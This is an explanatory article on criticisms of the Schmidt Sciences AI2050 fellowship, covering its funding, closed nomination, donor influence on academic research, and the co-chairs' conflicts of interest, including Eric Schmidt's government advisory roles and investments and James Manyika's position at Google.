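# Criticisms of AI2050, the Schmidt Sciences AI fellowship: donor influence, industry ties and breadth

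## What AI2050 is and who runs it

AI2050 is a fellowship programme for researchers in artificial intelligence (AI). Eric and Wendy Schmidt launched it in February 2022 and committed $125 million over five years. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, co-chairs it with James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. It has named 127 fellows in five yearly cohorts. Most are university researchers, and their fields range from computer science to philosophy and art.

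AI2050 faces three criticisms. The first is that a billionaire's money steers academic research towards the questions the billionaire prefers. The second is that the co-chairs have conflicts of interest, meaning private interests that could bias their decisions. The third is that the programme covers too much ground to do much about catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. How fair these criticisms are depends on who pays, who chooses and who gets to see the results.

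### Origins and aim

Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture through which the Schmidts then funded science, announced the programme and credited both co-chairs with conceiving it. Manyika had been an unpaid adviser to Schmidt Futures since 2019. The idea grew partly out of two publications. Schmidt had written *The Age of AI* with the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the computer scientist Dan Huttenlocher, and Manyika was editing an issue of the journal *Daedalus* on AI and society. Schmidt Futures also planned an expert group for the programme, and the first people it invited included contributors to Manyika's issue. The money, the ideas and some of the advice came from the co-chairs and people they already worked with, which is ordinary for a private foundation. If donor influence means any effect of a funder's preferences on which questions researchers study, who studies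 them or what they publish, any argument about it has to start with this arrangement.

Each fellow works on part of what the programme calls its motivating question: It is 2050, and AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial to society. What happened? Answering it means working backwards from that outcome to the problems people must have solved and the opportunities they must have taken to reach it. Because a great many things contribute to success, the answer includes work as different as a new drug that AI helped to discover and a method for keeping a very capable system under control. Someone who thought the main uncertainty about AI was whether humanity would survive it would probably have started with a narrower question and created a narrower programme.

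In 2024 Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit that grew out of the scientific work of Schmidt Futures, took over the fellowships and placed them in its centre for AI and advanced computing (Schmidt Sciences, 2024). Mark Greaves has been executive director under both organisations. Schmidt and Manyika were still co-chairs in October 2026, according to *MIT affiliates named 2026 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows* (Moore and Halpern, 2026).

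Schmidt Sciences is a subsidiary of a larger foundation, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, according to Schmidt Sciences' *FAQs*. Tax data in ProPublica's nonprofit database, on the page *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation*, list Eric Schmidt as the fund's president and a director in 2024 and Wendy Schmidt as a director, both unpaid. Eric Schmidt also co-chairs AI2050, which gives away some of the fund's money.

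### The fellowships and the money

AI2050 awards Senior Fellowships to established leaders in a field and Early Career Fellowships to postdoctoral researchers and academics who do not yet have tenure. Early career fellows also receive introductions to people who might help with their work. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community*, the programme's directory of fellows, gives the usual numbers as five senior and 15 early career awards a year. The programme has matched both numbers only in its first year.

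The projects vary a good deal. In the 2026 cohort, Andrea Bajcsy is working on ways to steer the behaviour of general-purpose robots (Kohlhaas, 2026, *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows*, Carnegie Mellon University). Chris Maddison is looking for ways to discover drugs when data are scarce (University of Toronto Department of Computer Science, *Chris Maddison awarded AI2050 fellowship to address data scarcity in drug discovery*). Bernhard Schölkopf, one of the cohort's members from ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, wants to build systems that learn about cause and effect by acting and experimenting.

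The size of an award depends on seniority and year. Schmidt Futures (2022) offered the first early career fellows up to $300,000 each over two years, and Schmidt Sciences offered the next group the same. For the seven senior fellows of 2023, Schmidt Futures set aside up to $7 million, or about $1 million each. Awards still ran for two years when Schmidt Sciences (2024) named the 2024 cohort that December. They now run for three. Schmidt Sciences announced more than $18 million for the 2025 cohort, which has 21 early career and seven senior fellows according to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge researcher awarded Schmidt Sciences fellowship ensure AI benefits society*. For 2026, Kohlhaas and the Toronto department both report a total of up to $16 million over three years.

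| Cohort | Senior | Early career | Total | Sum announced | Source for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5 | 15 | 20 | Up to $4 million for early career fellows; no sum in the launch announcement for senior fellows | Schmidt Futures |
| 2023 | 7 | 19 | 26 | Up to $7 million (senior) and up to $5.5 million (early career) | Schmidt Futures; Schmidt Sciences |
| 2024 | 5 | 20 | 25 | Up to $12 million | Schmidt Sciences |
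| 2025 | 7 | 21 | 28 | More than $18 million | Schmidt Sciences |
| 2026 | 6 | 22 | 28 | Up to $16 million | Kohlhaas |
| All | 30 | 97 | 127 | About $62.5 million | |

Divided evenly, the 2024 money comes to at most $480,000 per fellow over two years, and the 2026 money to at most about $570,000 over three. The maximum average per fellow per year therefore fell from $240,000 to about $190,000. These averages combine senior and early career fellows, so they don't show the size of individual grants.

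The announced sums add up to about $62.5 million, half of the $125 million originally pledged. That total leaves out the five senior fellows of 2022, who would add roughly $5 million if they received about as much as their successors did in 2023. Fellows can also get extra money for collaborations and computing, as Kohlhaas noted, and the programme has to pay staff and hold an annual gathering. Schmidt Sciences also mentions research from "collaborations with leading groups" and from the initiative itself. Any of these costs could be large, or a good part of the money may be unspent.

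ProPublica's summary tax data put the parent fund's charitable disbursements at about $160 million in 2022, $255 million in 2023 and $316 million in 2024, but do not list spending on AI2050 separately. The only item that clearly belongs to the programme is Greaves's pay, about $452,000 in 2024. The data also end in 2024, before the two cohorts with the largest announced sums. The most that the 2024 fellows could receive over two years is less than 4 per cent of what the fund disbursed in 2024 alone.

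None of this shows that the Schmidts have fallen short of their pledge. The announced sums are mostly upper limits on one type of spending, and the five years are not over. But an outsider can trace only about half of the promised money to named people and has to guess at the rest. Critics and defenders both tend to judge the programme's priorities by its list of fellows, which covers only that half.

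The five-year commitment ends in February 2027. *Schmidt Futures Launches AI2050 to Protect Our Human Future* (2022), from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, reported the launch on 17 February 2022. Stuart Russell, who directs the centre, was one of the first senior fellows. Kohlhaas's report on the 2026 cohort does not mention a renewal. The present fellows should not be much affected, since their three-year awards run well past February 2027, and whatever remains of the $125 million could pay for another cohort even if the Schmidts pledge nothing more.

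### How the programme chooses people and problems

AI2050 uses closed nomination, in which invited nominators put candidates forward and nobody can apply directly. On its pages about the programme, Schmidt Sciences does not identify the nominators or the people who make the final choice. Schmidt Futures named the first five senior fellows before it had explained its approach to nominations, which it promised in the same announcement to do later.

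There are decent reasons to rely on nominations. Applications take researchers a lot of time, most of it wasted, and nominators can suggest people who would never have thought to apply. But a researcher whom no nominator knows has no way to be considered.

The programme's record gives that worry some support, but not much. At the launch, Schmidt Futures said that fellows would come from Asia, Africa, Europe and Latin America, among other places. The Schmidt Sciences directory lists the 99 fellows of the first four cohorts. One works at an African institution (Kelly Chibale, at the University of Cape Town) and none at a Latin American one. Twelve are at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Moore and Halpern add five more for 2026. But the directory also includes fellows at three Indian institutes, two universities in Singapore and Marist University, a small institution in New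 York State. Open competitions tend to favour famous universities too. Without a list of the people nominators passed over, it is hard to say how much of the pattern comes from closed nomination and how much from the way academic AI is already distributed.

Each award must also address at least one of the ten problems on the programme's working list of hard problems, which range from making AI more capable to working out what it means to be human. Manyika (2023) compiled the list, published as *Working List of Hard Problems in AI*, from research and other initiatives in which the two co-chairs had taken part, and from many conversations with people who develop AI or study its effects on society. Manyika does not name those people or mention a public consultation or outside review on the page with the list.

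Manyika does not present the list as comprehensive or final, and Schmidt Futures promised at the outset to update it often. The version on the programme's site dates from June 2023, and AI2050 has announced 107 of its 127 fellows since then. AI has changed so much in that time that this is a long while to go without updating a working list. Perhaps the categories are broad enough that nobody has felt the need to revise them.

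Schmidt Sciences says that work supported by AI2050 is open-source and published. Funders can distort research by burying findings they dislike, and this rule, if enforced, would mostly prevent that form of donor influence. It would also deny the Schmidts private access to the work they fund. But the rule applies only to completed research, so it doesn't affect which projects get money, and a funder who chooses the research questions has little need to suppress the results. Schmidt Sciences states the rule in a single sentence that doesn't mention deadlines or exceptions.

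The same page has no conflict-of-interest policy and no recusal policy saying when a co-chair must stay out of a decision, though such rules may exist internally. It is also unclear how much the co-chairs are involved in individual awards, as opposed to setting the direction and leaving the choices to Greaves and the staff. If Schmidt and Manyika never see the nominations, their outside interests could affect the fellowships only through the list of problems and the choice of staff. The case for a published recusal rule is much stronger if they approve each fellow.

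### Who has criticised AI2050

Very few people have criticised AI2050 by name. The main exception is a set of comments about the programme's breadth, posted on an online forum in 2022, the year it launched. The arguments about donor influence come almost entirely from a wider literature on technology philanthropy. Those about conflicts of interest come almost entirely from criticism of Schmidt's other activities, above all as chair from 2018 to 2021 of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised the government.

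Arguments borrowed from other cases can still be good, but only if AI2050 shares the feature that made the original case objectionable. Sometimes it plainly does. Its donor is also its co-chair, which is at least the structure that critics of technology philanthropy worry about. In other cases the comparison is much harder to make. The chairman of a public commission helps shape how a government uses public money and authority, while the co-chair of a private fellowship gives private money to academics, who are free to turn it down.

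The lack of published criticism is also weak evidence either way. Much of what has been published about AI2050 comes from the programme itself or from universities congratulating their own staff, and neither has any reason to look for faults. The academics who know the programme best have mostly received its money or might hope to, and since they cannot apply, they depend on someone who thinks well of them to nominate them. But there may also be few people who object to a programme that gives a few dozen researchers a year a moderate sum and asks them to publish.

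## Whether a billionaire donor steers academic AI research

Donors can influence research by choosing the questions, choosing the people who work on them, or interfering after making an award. They can also influence it without doing anything, if researchers who hope for funding avoid work that might annoy them. This self-censorship is the hardest form of influence to detect, because its effect is that some papers don't get written.

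AI2050's rules let the programme choose research questions, through the hard problems list that Manyika compiled, and researchers, through closed nomination. Almost any funder makes similar choices, so this alone is a weak criticism.

Interfering later is harder because fellows have to publish their work, so an unwelcome result should still come out. But a funder can stop paying. Schmidt Sciences says in its *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a guide for applicants to a sister programme, that it pays for large multi-year projects as a series of one-year gifts. Funding for later years is "not assured" and depends on how well the team is meeting the goals in its own proposal. That condition is reasonable, but someone at Schmidt Sciences has to judge whether a team has met it. If AI2050 pays its three-year fellowships in the same way, a fellow has some reason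 to keep the funder happy until the third payment arrives.

Rules do little to prevent self-censorship. Closed nomination may reduce it slightly, because there is no open call to tailor an application to. But a young academic who wants a fellowship has to impress potential nominators without knowing who they are, and the safest way to do that is to avoid offending anyone.

### The general case against large donors

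The political theorist Rob Reich made a well-known case against large philanthropy in *Just Giving* (2018) and summarised it in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. He criticises American foundations in general, and the book predates AI2050.

Reich's argument starts with the tax deduction for charitable gifts. In 2017, an American in the top tax bracket who deducted a $1,000 gift really paid $610, because the government gave up $390 in tax. Someone on the median income who did the same would have paid $850. Taxpayers therefore help fund donors' choices, and they cover a larger share when the donor is rich. Reich puts the total cost to the federal government at more than $50 billion in 2016.

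Reich's main objection is about power, so abolishing the subsidy would not remove it. A company goes out of business if nobody wants what it sells, and voters can remove a politician, but a foundation has neither customers nor voters. The people who deal with it most closely want its money, so they have little reason to criticise it.

Most of this applies to AI2050. Nobody outside the Schmidts' organisations can remove Eric Schmidt as co-chair. Reich also complains that foundations can operate in near secrecy, and AI2050 has improved on this point. *Eric Schmidt’s Expanding Influence Apparatus*, an investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, a group critical of large technology companies, reports that Schmidt Futures, which launched AI2050, was run through a limited liability company that had no duty to disclose its grants. AI2050 published its fellows' names anyway, and it now belongs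 to a nonprofit.

Reich does not want to abolish foundations, though. Politicians need results before the next election and companies need profits, so neither has much reason to pay for an experiment that might fail or take decades. A foundation can fund one because it answers to nobody. If the experiment works, the state can take it over, as American towns did with the public libraries that Andrew Carnegie paid to build. Reich calls this the discovery argument, and it sets a standard that many foundations fail to meet.

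AI2050 partly meets Reich's standard. Schmidt Sciences describes the research it supports as "typically hard to fund but socially beneficial", which is what Reich thinks foundations are for. But three years is not a long horizon, and many fellows work at universities that attract plenty of other money. Reich also recommends that outside experts periodically review a large foundation's strategy. Publishing such a review of AI2050's first five years would answer much of the criticism at little expense.

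### Four premises, tested on AI2050

Applied to this programme, the argument that a donor steers research needs something like the following premises:

1. The donor's circle decides which problems count.
2. Invited nominators decide which researchers the programme considers.
3. Researchers adapt their work to the money on offer.
4. The donor's priorities differ from the public's.

If all four are true, AI2050 moves academic research away from what the public would choose.

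The premise about problems is true, but the list can do little to steer researchers. Manyika includes several subjects that a former head of Google might prefer to avoid: competition and network effects (the tendency of a service to become more valuable as more people use it, which helps large firms stay large), the governance of the most capable AI systems, autonomous weapons, and treaties whose terms countries could verify. The list does lean towards building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Its first item treats this as one of the "beneficial and exciting possibilities" to be realised. A researcher who thinks nobody should build it could probably fit a project under treaties or governance, but the project would go against the spirit of the list.

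Nominators decide whom the programme considers, so it matters whether they pass on the donor's preferences. They could do so without any instruction. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds only scientists whose views and methods already suit it, and then leaves them alone. Each scientist stays honest and independent, but the funded ones publish more, win promotion and train students, so the field gradually moves towards the company's view. The paper is about companies, but the mechanism would work just as well for a private donor with strong opinions.

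Some older evidence suggests that Schmidt took an interest in who got money. Abdalla and Abdalla cite a 2019 article in The Intercept, which reported that Schmidt received advice on which academic AI ethicists his private foundation should fund. Foundations commonly take such advice, and the report doesn't show that Schmidt chose ethicists for being friendly.

The best-known attempt to study whether AI researchers adapt their work to their funding is *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which compared large technology companies' funding of AI research with the tobacco industry's funding of health research. Abdalla and Abdalla listed 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and searched their websites and CVs for money from 14 companies. They could establish the funding history of 149 professors, and 77 of these (52 per cent)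 had received a grant or award from one of the companies at some point. Of the 33 professors with a known funding history who had published on the ethics of AI since 2015, 19 had received such money. The figure rose to 32 of 33 when student funding and past jobs, including internships, were also counted.

Even a summer internship 15 years ago counts towards that last figure. The 52 per cent would fall to 29 if none of the professors with unknown histories had taken company money. The study measures how common the money was, not whether it changed anyone's research. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove any intention to influence academia, but they believe the incentives distort research regardless.

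In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) analysed 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. In the last five of those years, companies funded about 10 per cent of papers, and 12 per cent of the company-funded papers became highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of those with public or nonprofit funding. Company funding may bring papers more attention, but companies may equally be good at finding researchers whom others would have cited anyway.

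*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) addresses steering more directly, because it examines research topics. Of 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, 49 per cent had an author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Such ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. One would expect this pattern if companies preferred scientists to study users instead of products. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot definitively show that the money redirected anyone, and the scientists may already have had those interests.

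None of these three studies shows causation. All three also concern companies, and their methods would not count an AI2050 award as industry money, since a nonprofit pays it. But if selection works as Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe, a donor could still steer research without anyone changing their work for the money. The donor only has to enable some people to do more than they otherwise would. Schmidt Sciences can hardly deny that AI2050 does this, because that is the point of funding work that is hard to fund.

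The weakest premise is that the donor's priorities differ from the public's. No official statement of the public's priorities for AI research exists. Government agencies mostly ask panels of scientists, not taxpayers, to assess grant proposals, within budgets that elected politicians set. Much of the hard problems list, from medicine to the reliability of AI systems, would fit in a government programme. Schmidt's investments in AI are a reason to suspect a difference, but to show one, a critic would have to name research that the public wants and AI2050 avoids.

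### New America, 2017

Critics of Schmidt's giving most naturally cite a case at New America, a Washington think tank that he chaired until 2016. The case did not involve AI2050. By 2017 New America had received more than $21 million from Google, Schmidt and his family's foundation, according to the Benton Institute's *Google Critic Ousted From New America*, a summary of a New York Times report. New America also housed Open Markets, a team led by Barry Lynn that studied monopolies and often criticised large technology companies.

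Trouble started in 2016, when Open Markets organised a conference on corporate concentration with Senator Elizabeth Warren as the main speaker. Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's chief executive, was trying to get more money from Google. *Has the New America Foundation Lost its Way?* (Cohen, 2018) quotes an email in which Slaughter told Lynn to think about "how you are imperiling funding for others".

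In June 2017 the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion for breaking competition law, and Lynn posted a statement on New America's website praising the decision. Lynn says Schmidt complained to Slaughter. The statement disappeared and came back a few hours later. Within days Slaughter told Lynn that Open Markets would have to leave. New America dismissed Lynn at the end of August, when the New York Times published the story.

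The two sides disagree about why. Sarah Miller, a member of the team, gave its account in Axios' *Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank* (2017). According to Miller, Lynn said Slaughter had told him that Schmidt was ready to withdraw all his funding unless the team left. A Google spokesperson told Axios that Schmidt had made no such threat and that Google's funding for 2017 had not changed.

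New America (2017) said it was "absolutely false" that Google had lobbied for the team's removal, which it attributed to Lynn's repeated breaches of its standards of openness and collegiality. According to the Benton Institute's *New America Chair Says Google Didn’t Prompt Critic’s Ouster*, Jonathan Soros, a co-chair of the board, told staff that neither Google nor Schmidt had tried to interfere. The Intercept (2017) obtained Lynn's side of the correspondence. Lynn wrote to Slaughter that he understood from their meeting that Google's reaction was the reason for the removal, and Slaughter replied that it was not.

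The board then hired a consultant, who interviewed nearly 40 people. Cohen reports that most of the employees interviewed were confident of New America's independence and did not blame a funder for Lynn's departure. But the board was hardly a neutral client, and the people most likely to disagree had left with Lynn. New America began publishing the size and purpose of each donation, but chose not to adopt a policy on whether staff should warn donors about work they might dislike.

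None of this establishes that Schmidt asked for anyone's removal. The 2016 email is better evidence than anything from 2017, because New America released it and nobody disputes it. In it, a manager who wanted a donor's money told a researcher to worry about that money. Nobody has produced evidence that a threat from the donor prompted it, but a warning like this can start self-censorship at an institution even without a threat.

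AI2050's fellows face a real risk of similar pressure, but a much smaller one than Lynn faced. The Register's *A furious think-tank boss, Google, and an academic 'fired'* (2017) reported that Slaughter conceded think tanks are less independent of their funders than universities are. The fellows mostly work for universities that Schmidt does not chair and that have many other sources of income. A tenured professor who praised a fine against Google would have little to fear. But about three-quarters of the fellows received early career awards, before they had tenure, and a head of department who hopes for a large gift could send an email much like Slaughter's.

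### Fellows whose work runs against the donor

Some AI2050 fellows do work that is awkward for large AI companies. Percy Liang, a senior fellow from the first cohort, leads Marin, a project to develop large language models in the open. In November 2025 Schmidt Sciences promoted Marin on social media as "directly challenging centralized LLM development". It also promoted an essay by Linda Eggert, an early career fellow who questions whether people should hand life-changing decisions to AI.

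Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist chosen in 2023, is a more complicated example. Schmidt has often argued that the United States must invest heavily in AI to keep its lead over China. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that inventing a technology first matters less than spreading it through the whole economy, and has written elsewhere that observers overrate China because they overlook how weak it is at spreading technology. This weakens some of the alarm about a race with China, but it is still advice on how a country can stay ahead, and Schmidt could accept most of it.

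These cases are good evidence against a crude filter, but weaker evidence against a moderate bias, which would leave room for a few dissenters. The programme chose Liang more than three years before the post about Marin, so that example mainly suggests that the funder doesn't try to hide such work afterwards. Lynn urged governments to act against the donor's own company, and none of the three does that. A better test would compare the topics of all the fellows with those of similar researchers whom the programme did not choose. The list of fellows is public, so somebody could attempt this.

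### How much $25 million a year can buy

AI2050's pledge comes to $25 million a year. In 2021 the US government spent $1.5 billion on academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent about as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Each sum is about 60 times AI2050's annual budget. Corporate spending on AI has grown enormously since then, so the programme's share of all AI research must now be even smaller, and it cannot steer the field as a whole.

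AI2050's funding could still matter a great deal in a small part of academic AI research. A professor of machine learning may have several large grants, while a philosopher who receives $300,000 can hire people for the first time. Donor influence is therefore most likely in subjects where money is scarce, including the ethics and politics of AI, which produce much of the independent criticism of technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla would allow company funding for some technical problems but want anyone who studies the social effects of a company's technology to be financially independent of it. By that standard, AI2050's awards in robotics or drug discovery are not much of a worry, but its fewer awards in ethics and governance deserve a closer look.

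Cuts to public science would make private money more important. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation cancelled more than a thousand grants, and the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the foundation's 2026 budget by more than half. Congress rejected most of that cut, and the administration had prioritized AI in its request, so AI researchers were safer than most. Those who lost grants had more reason to look for donors, but AI2050 was of little use to them because it takes fewer than 30 people a year and doesn't accept applications.

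They could have turned to Schmidt Sciences' programme on trustworthy AI, which does take applications. But it limits overheads, the share of an award that pays for costs such as buildings and administration, to 10 per cent, much less than American universities usually recover on federal grants. A university that replaced a lost federal grant with the same sum on those terms would have more money for the project itself but less for keeping the laboratory open.

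## Schmidt's investments and government posts, and Manyika's job at Google

AI2050's co-chairs have something to gain from steering research, because Schmidt has invested in AI companies and Manyika works for one.

That gives them conflicts of interest, which are easy to confuse with bias and misconduct. A judge who owns shares in a company on trial has a conflict of interest, even if the judge rules fairly. If the shares affect the ruling, the judge is biased. If the judge hides the shares when the rules require disclosure, that is misconduct. A list of someone's investments can sound like an accusation of corruption when it only describes a conflict of interest.

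The criticism has little force unless a critic can show a private interest, a decision at AI2050 that could serve it, and the lack of an adequate safeguard. Hardly anyone has tried to do this. The Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinises corporate influence on the US government, includes the fellowships in its 2026 profile of Schmidt but does not explain how he might profit from them. The detailed criticism is about his government posts.

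### What Schmidt owns

In May 2021 Anthropic (2021), which makes the Claude models, announced that it had raised $124 million and named Schmidt among the investors, without giving the size of his stake. Schmidt still chaired the NSCAI at the time, although the commission had published its final report almost three months earlier.

He also invested through Innovation Endeavors, a venture capital firm he co-founded. It backed Rebellion Defense, which makes AI software for the military, and Duality Technologies, an encryption company. Republican senator Charles Grassley (2023), citing press reports, also lists Google, the data science company Abacus.AI and SandboxAQ, which combines AI with quantum technology, among Schmidt's investments. Schmidt has chaired SandboxAQ's board since 2022, according to the Schmidt Sciences page of his website. In 2026 he founded Bolt Data and Energy, which aims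 to build a large network of data centres for AI.

The foundation that owns Schmidt Sciences has had AI investments too. In 2019 it put nearly $17 million into a fund that channels money to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm with many AI holdings, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry*. The foundation still held most of that investment in the latest tax filing available in April 2024. This was embarrassing for Schmidt, who was warning Congress about Chinese AI, but it matters less for AI2050, because the sum is about a twentieth of what the foundation gave away in 2024 and a charitable foundation cannot give its investment profits to its founders.

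### The commission and the Pentagon

The case against Schmidt's role at the NSCAI is much stronger than any known case against AI2050. The commission's final report asked the government to double its spending on AI research and development, to $32 billion a year by 2026. In October 2022 CNBC reported that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he led the commission. One was in Beacon, a logistics company that uses AI in its products for freight shippers. Schmidt had disclosed that investment to the government, but the press was the first to connect it publicly with his advisory work.

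In December 2022 the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (2022) wrote to the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, about the NSCAI and the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory body that Schmidt had also chaired. She was particularly concerned about companies that won government work while Schmidt was advising the government. The US Air Force chose Rebellion as one of the companies that could receive up to $950 million in contracts. Duality won a contract from the Pentagon's research agency, worth $14.5 million according to the Revolving Door Project.

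These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. The $950 million was a ceiling, so it does not show what Rebellion earned, and Warren cites no evidence that Schmidt intervened in either award. Warren also mentions a $17 million Pentagon subcontract that Google won for image recognition software while Schmidt was on the board. But Google declined to renew that work after more than 3,000 employees protested, so it is a poor example of a company exploiting a friend in government.

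The budget recommendation is a better example, because someone who invests in AI companies and advises the government to spend billions more on AI stands to gain if the government agrees. Warren quotes Schmidt as saying that the commission had helped to get one bill "modified by $200 billion".

It is unclear whether this broke any rule. Federal law bars members of such boards from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that affects their own finances, with penalties of up to five years in prison. A contract for Rebellion would clearly be a particular matter. A recommendation to double spending on AI research may well not be, because it would help so many companies. In her letter, Warren says the Pentagon may have failed to apply the conflict rules, but she does not accuse Schmidt of a crime.

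Schmidt's defenders can point to his disclosures. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) reports that he gave the government a 38-page statement of his financial interests when he joined the NSCAI, far longer than his fellow commissioners' statements. The commission also included executives from Google, Oracle and Amazon, so its ties to industry were obvious. Congress wanted advice about a technology that companies were mostly developing, and the people who understood it tended to have a financial stake in it.

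This is a fair defence of having Schmidt on the commission, but a less convincing one of the secrecy. Winters works for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that requested the 38 pages under freedom of information law and received none. The group also had to sue before the commission opened its meetings and records to the public. If only officials can read a disclosure, it protects the public only when those officials act on it. Warren therefore asked whether Schmidt had received any waivers from the ethics rules, and whether anyone had advised him to sell his stake in Beacon or step aside. Unlike the list of investments, the answers would show whether the safeguard worked.

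The closest thing to evidence of misconduct is a set of emails about a trip to China, which the Tech Transparency Project obtained. In September 2019 an employee of Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, asked NSCAI staff to suggest people he could meet there "in a personal capacity". A research director at the commission replied that they would be happy to help. Federal rules forbid officials like Schmidt from using subordinates' working time for private purposes. The emails do not show what the staff suggested, and a conversation about Chinese AI could have served the commission as well as Schmidt. But they show that his philanthropic staff and his government staff did not always keep their work separate. Schmidt Futures launched AI2050 less than three years later.

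### Salaries at the White House

Schmidt's critics also objected to his funding of government staff. American law lets outsiders work temporarily in a federal agency while somebody else pays them. In March 2022 Politico reported that Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid Marc Aidinoff and other staff at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In December it reported that Schmidt's money had helped pay over two dozen Biden officials.

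Grassley described the arrangement in a January 2023 letter to the science office. Schmidt Futures, a limited liability company, reportedly could not fund such posts directly. It instead gave money to a project at the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit, which placed fellows in the government and paid them. Grassley worried that these fellows might serve the interests of Schmidt's technology companies, and asked for their names, job descriptions and any conflict-of-interest agreements.

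One can reasonably reply that Schmidt Futures was one of more than 20 backers of the project, and that Aidinoff's fellowship lasted six weeks, ending when he became the office's acting chief of staff. E&E News' *Meet the climate and energy wonks in Biden’s embattled science office* reports that the office's defenders said it had long relied on fellows paid by outside organisations.

But Politico also found that White House officials sometimes treated the federation and Schmidt Futures as interchangeable. And according to Winters, the science office's own lawyers were concerned enough to urge another staff member to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded.

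This is the closest parallel to AI2050 in Schmidt's record, because it also involved fellowships. But the people in the science office had a duty to the public and could affect policies that mattered to Schmidt's companies. An AI2050 fellow who studies robots or moral philosophy at a university has no comparable power to do him a favour.

### Whether any of this applies to a fellowship

AI2050 gives grants. It does not write regulations or award government contracts, so Schmidt cannot use it to direct public money towards his investments. Investing the $125 million would also be a much better way to make money. If a fellow invents a better way to train robots, the fellow has to publish it, and companies that Schmidt has never invested in can use it too.

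Schmidt could still benefit in smaller ways. A co-chair meets talented researchers early and may hear about a new company before other investors do. An award also gives the recipient some prestige, which could help a company he already has a stake in.

The programme may also help Schmidt politically. He chairs the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private successor to the NSCAI that campaigns for American leadership in AI, and remains its main funder, according to Fortune (2025). The project belongs to the same foundation as Schmidt Sciences. A donor who wants governments to support rapid AI development probably gets a more sympathetic hearing if he also funds more than a hundred respected academics to make AI beneficial. That would be true even if his motives were entirely good, and the same could be said of almost any philanthropist with political views.

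The financial worry is easier to test, by comparing Schmidt's investments with the companies that fellows have founded or led. At least one company appears in both groups.

### Fei-Fei Li and World Labs

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, created ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that helped start the modern AI boom. *Anima Anandkumar and Fei-Fei Li Named AI2050 Senior Fellows* (Peltz, 2023) reported that she became a senior fellow in October 2023. The award was for a two-year project to develop robots that can do 1,000 everyday household tasks. Schmidt Sciences lists the project under the first item on its hard problems list, which covers capabilities research.

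In 2024 Li co-founded World Labs, which develops AI that can understand and generate three-dimensional spaces, and became its chief executive. In September the company announced that it had raised $230 million (Reuters, *'AI godmother' Fei-Fei Li raises $230 million to launch AI startup*, 2024). Maginative's *World Labs Emerges from Stealth with $230 Million* lists Schmidt among the individual investors, along with Marc Benioff of Salesforce and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman.

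Schmidt had therefore invested in a fellow's company less than a year into a two-year award from his own programme. This is a conflict of interest, because if the project had run into trouble, Schmidt Sciences would have had to judge the work of someone whose company its co-founder partly owned.

It is much weaker evidence of favouritism. The award came before the company launched, and Li was already one of the best-known AI researchers in the world, so her reputation alone could explain the choice. Her share of the senior fellows' money was probably about $1 million, compared with the $230 million the company raised from investors. Venture capital firms led that investment, and Schmidt, as a former head of Google, could surely have met Li without the fellowship programme.

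The research and the company overlap, and the overlap has grown. Li told AI2050 that she wanted to combine spatial intelligence, the ability to understand a three-dimensional world, with robots that act in it. World Labs works on spatial intelligence and announced in July 2026 that it was buying SceniX, a robotics company (World Labs, 2026). Ideas from the fellowship could well be useful there. But Li said that BEHAVIOR, the simulated household environment that Schmidt Sciences helped fund, is open source, so World Labs' competitors can use it too.

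Disclosure is the weakest part of the arrangement. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, an interview with Li on the AI2050 website, mentions that she runs World Labs but not that Schmidt invested in it, which would have taken only one more sentence. It is also unclear whether Schmidt still has a stake. World Labs' *About Us* lists only organisations as investors, and the company did not name him when it announced another $1 billion of funding in February 2026.

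One case among 127 fellows does not show how common such overlaps are. Schmidt Sciences could settle this by publishing a list of fellows' companies in which either co-chair has invested, with the dates. The criticism would be much weaker if World Labs were the only one, but serious if there were ten and some of the investments came before the awards.

### Manyika at Google

Manyika advised Schmidt Futures without pay from 2019 and joined Google in January 2022, a month before the launch of AI2050. Since both co-chairs conceived the programme, they had probably worked out most of it before Manyika had a job at Google to protect. But he published the hard problems list in 2023, more than a year after joining the company.

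Manyika now oversees Google Research and Google Labs, which builds experimental AI products, and reports to Google's chief executive, according to *James Manyika* (Schmidt Sciences). His job gives him a strong professional interest in what AI researchers do next. He also works for one company, while Schmidt has money in many and can choose what to do with it.

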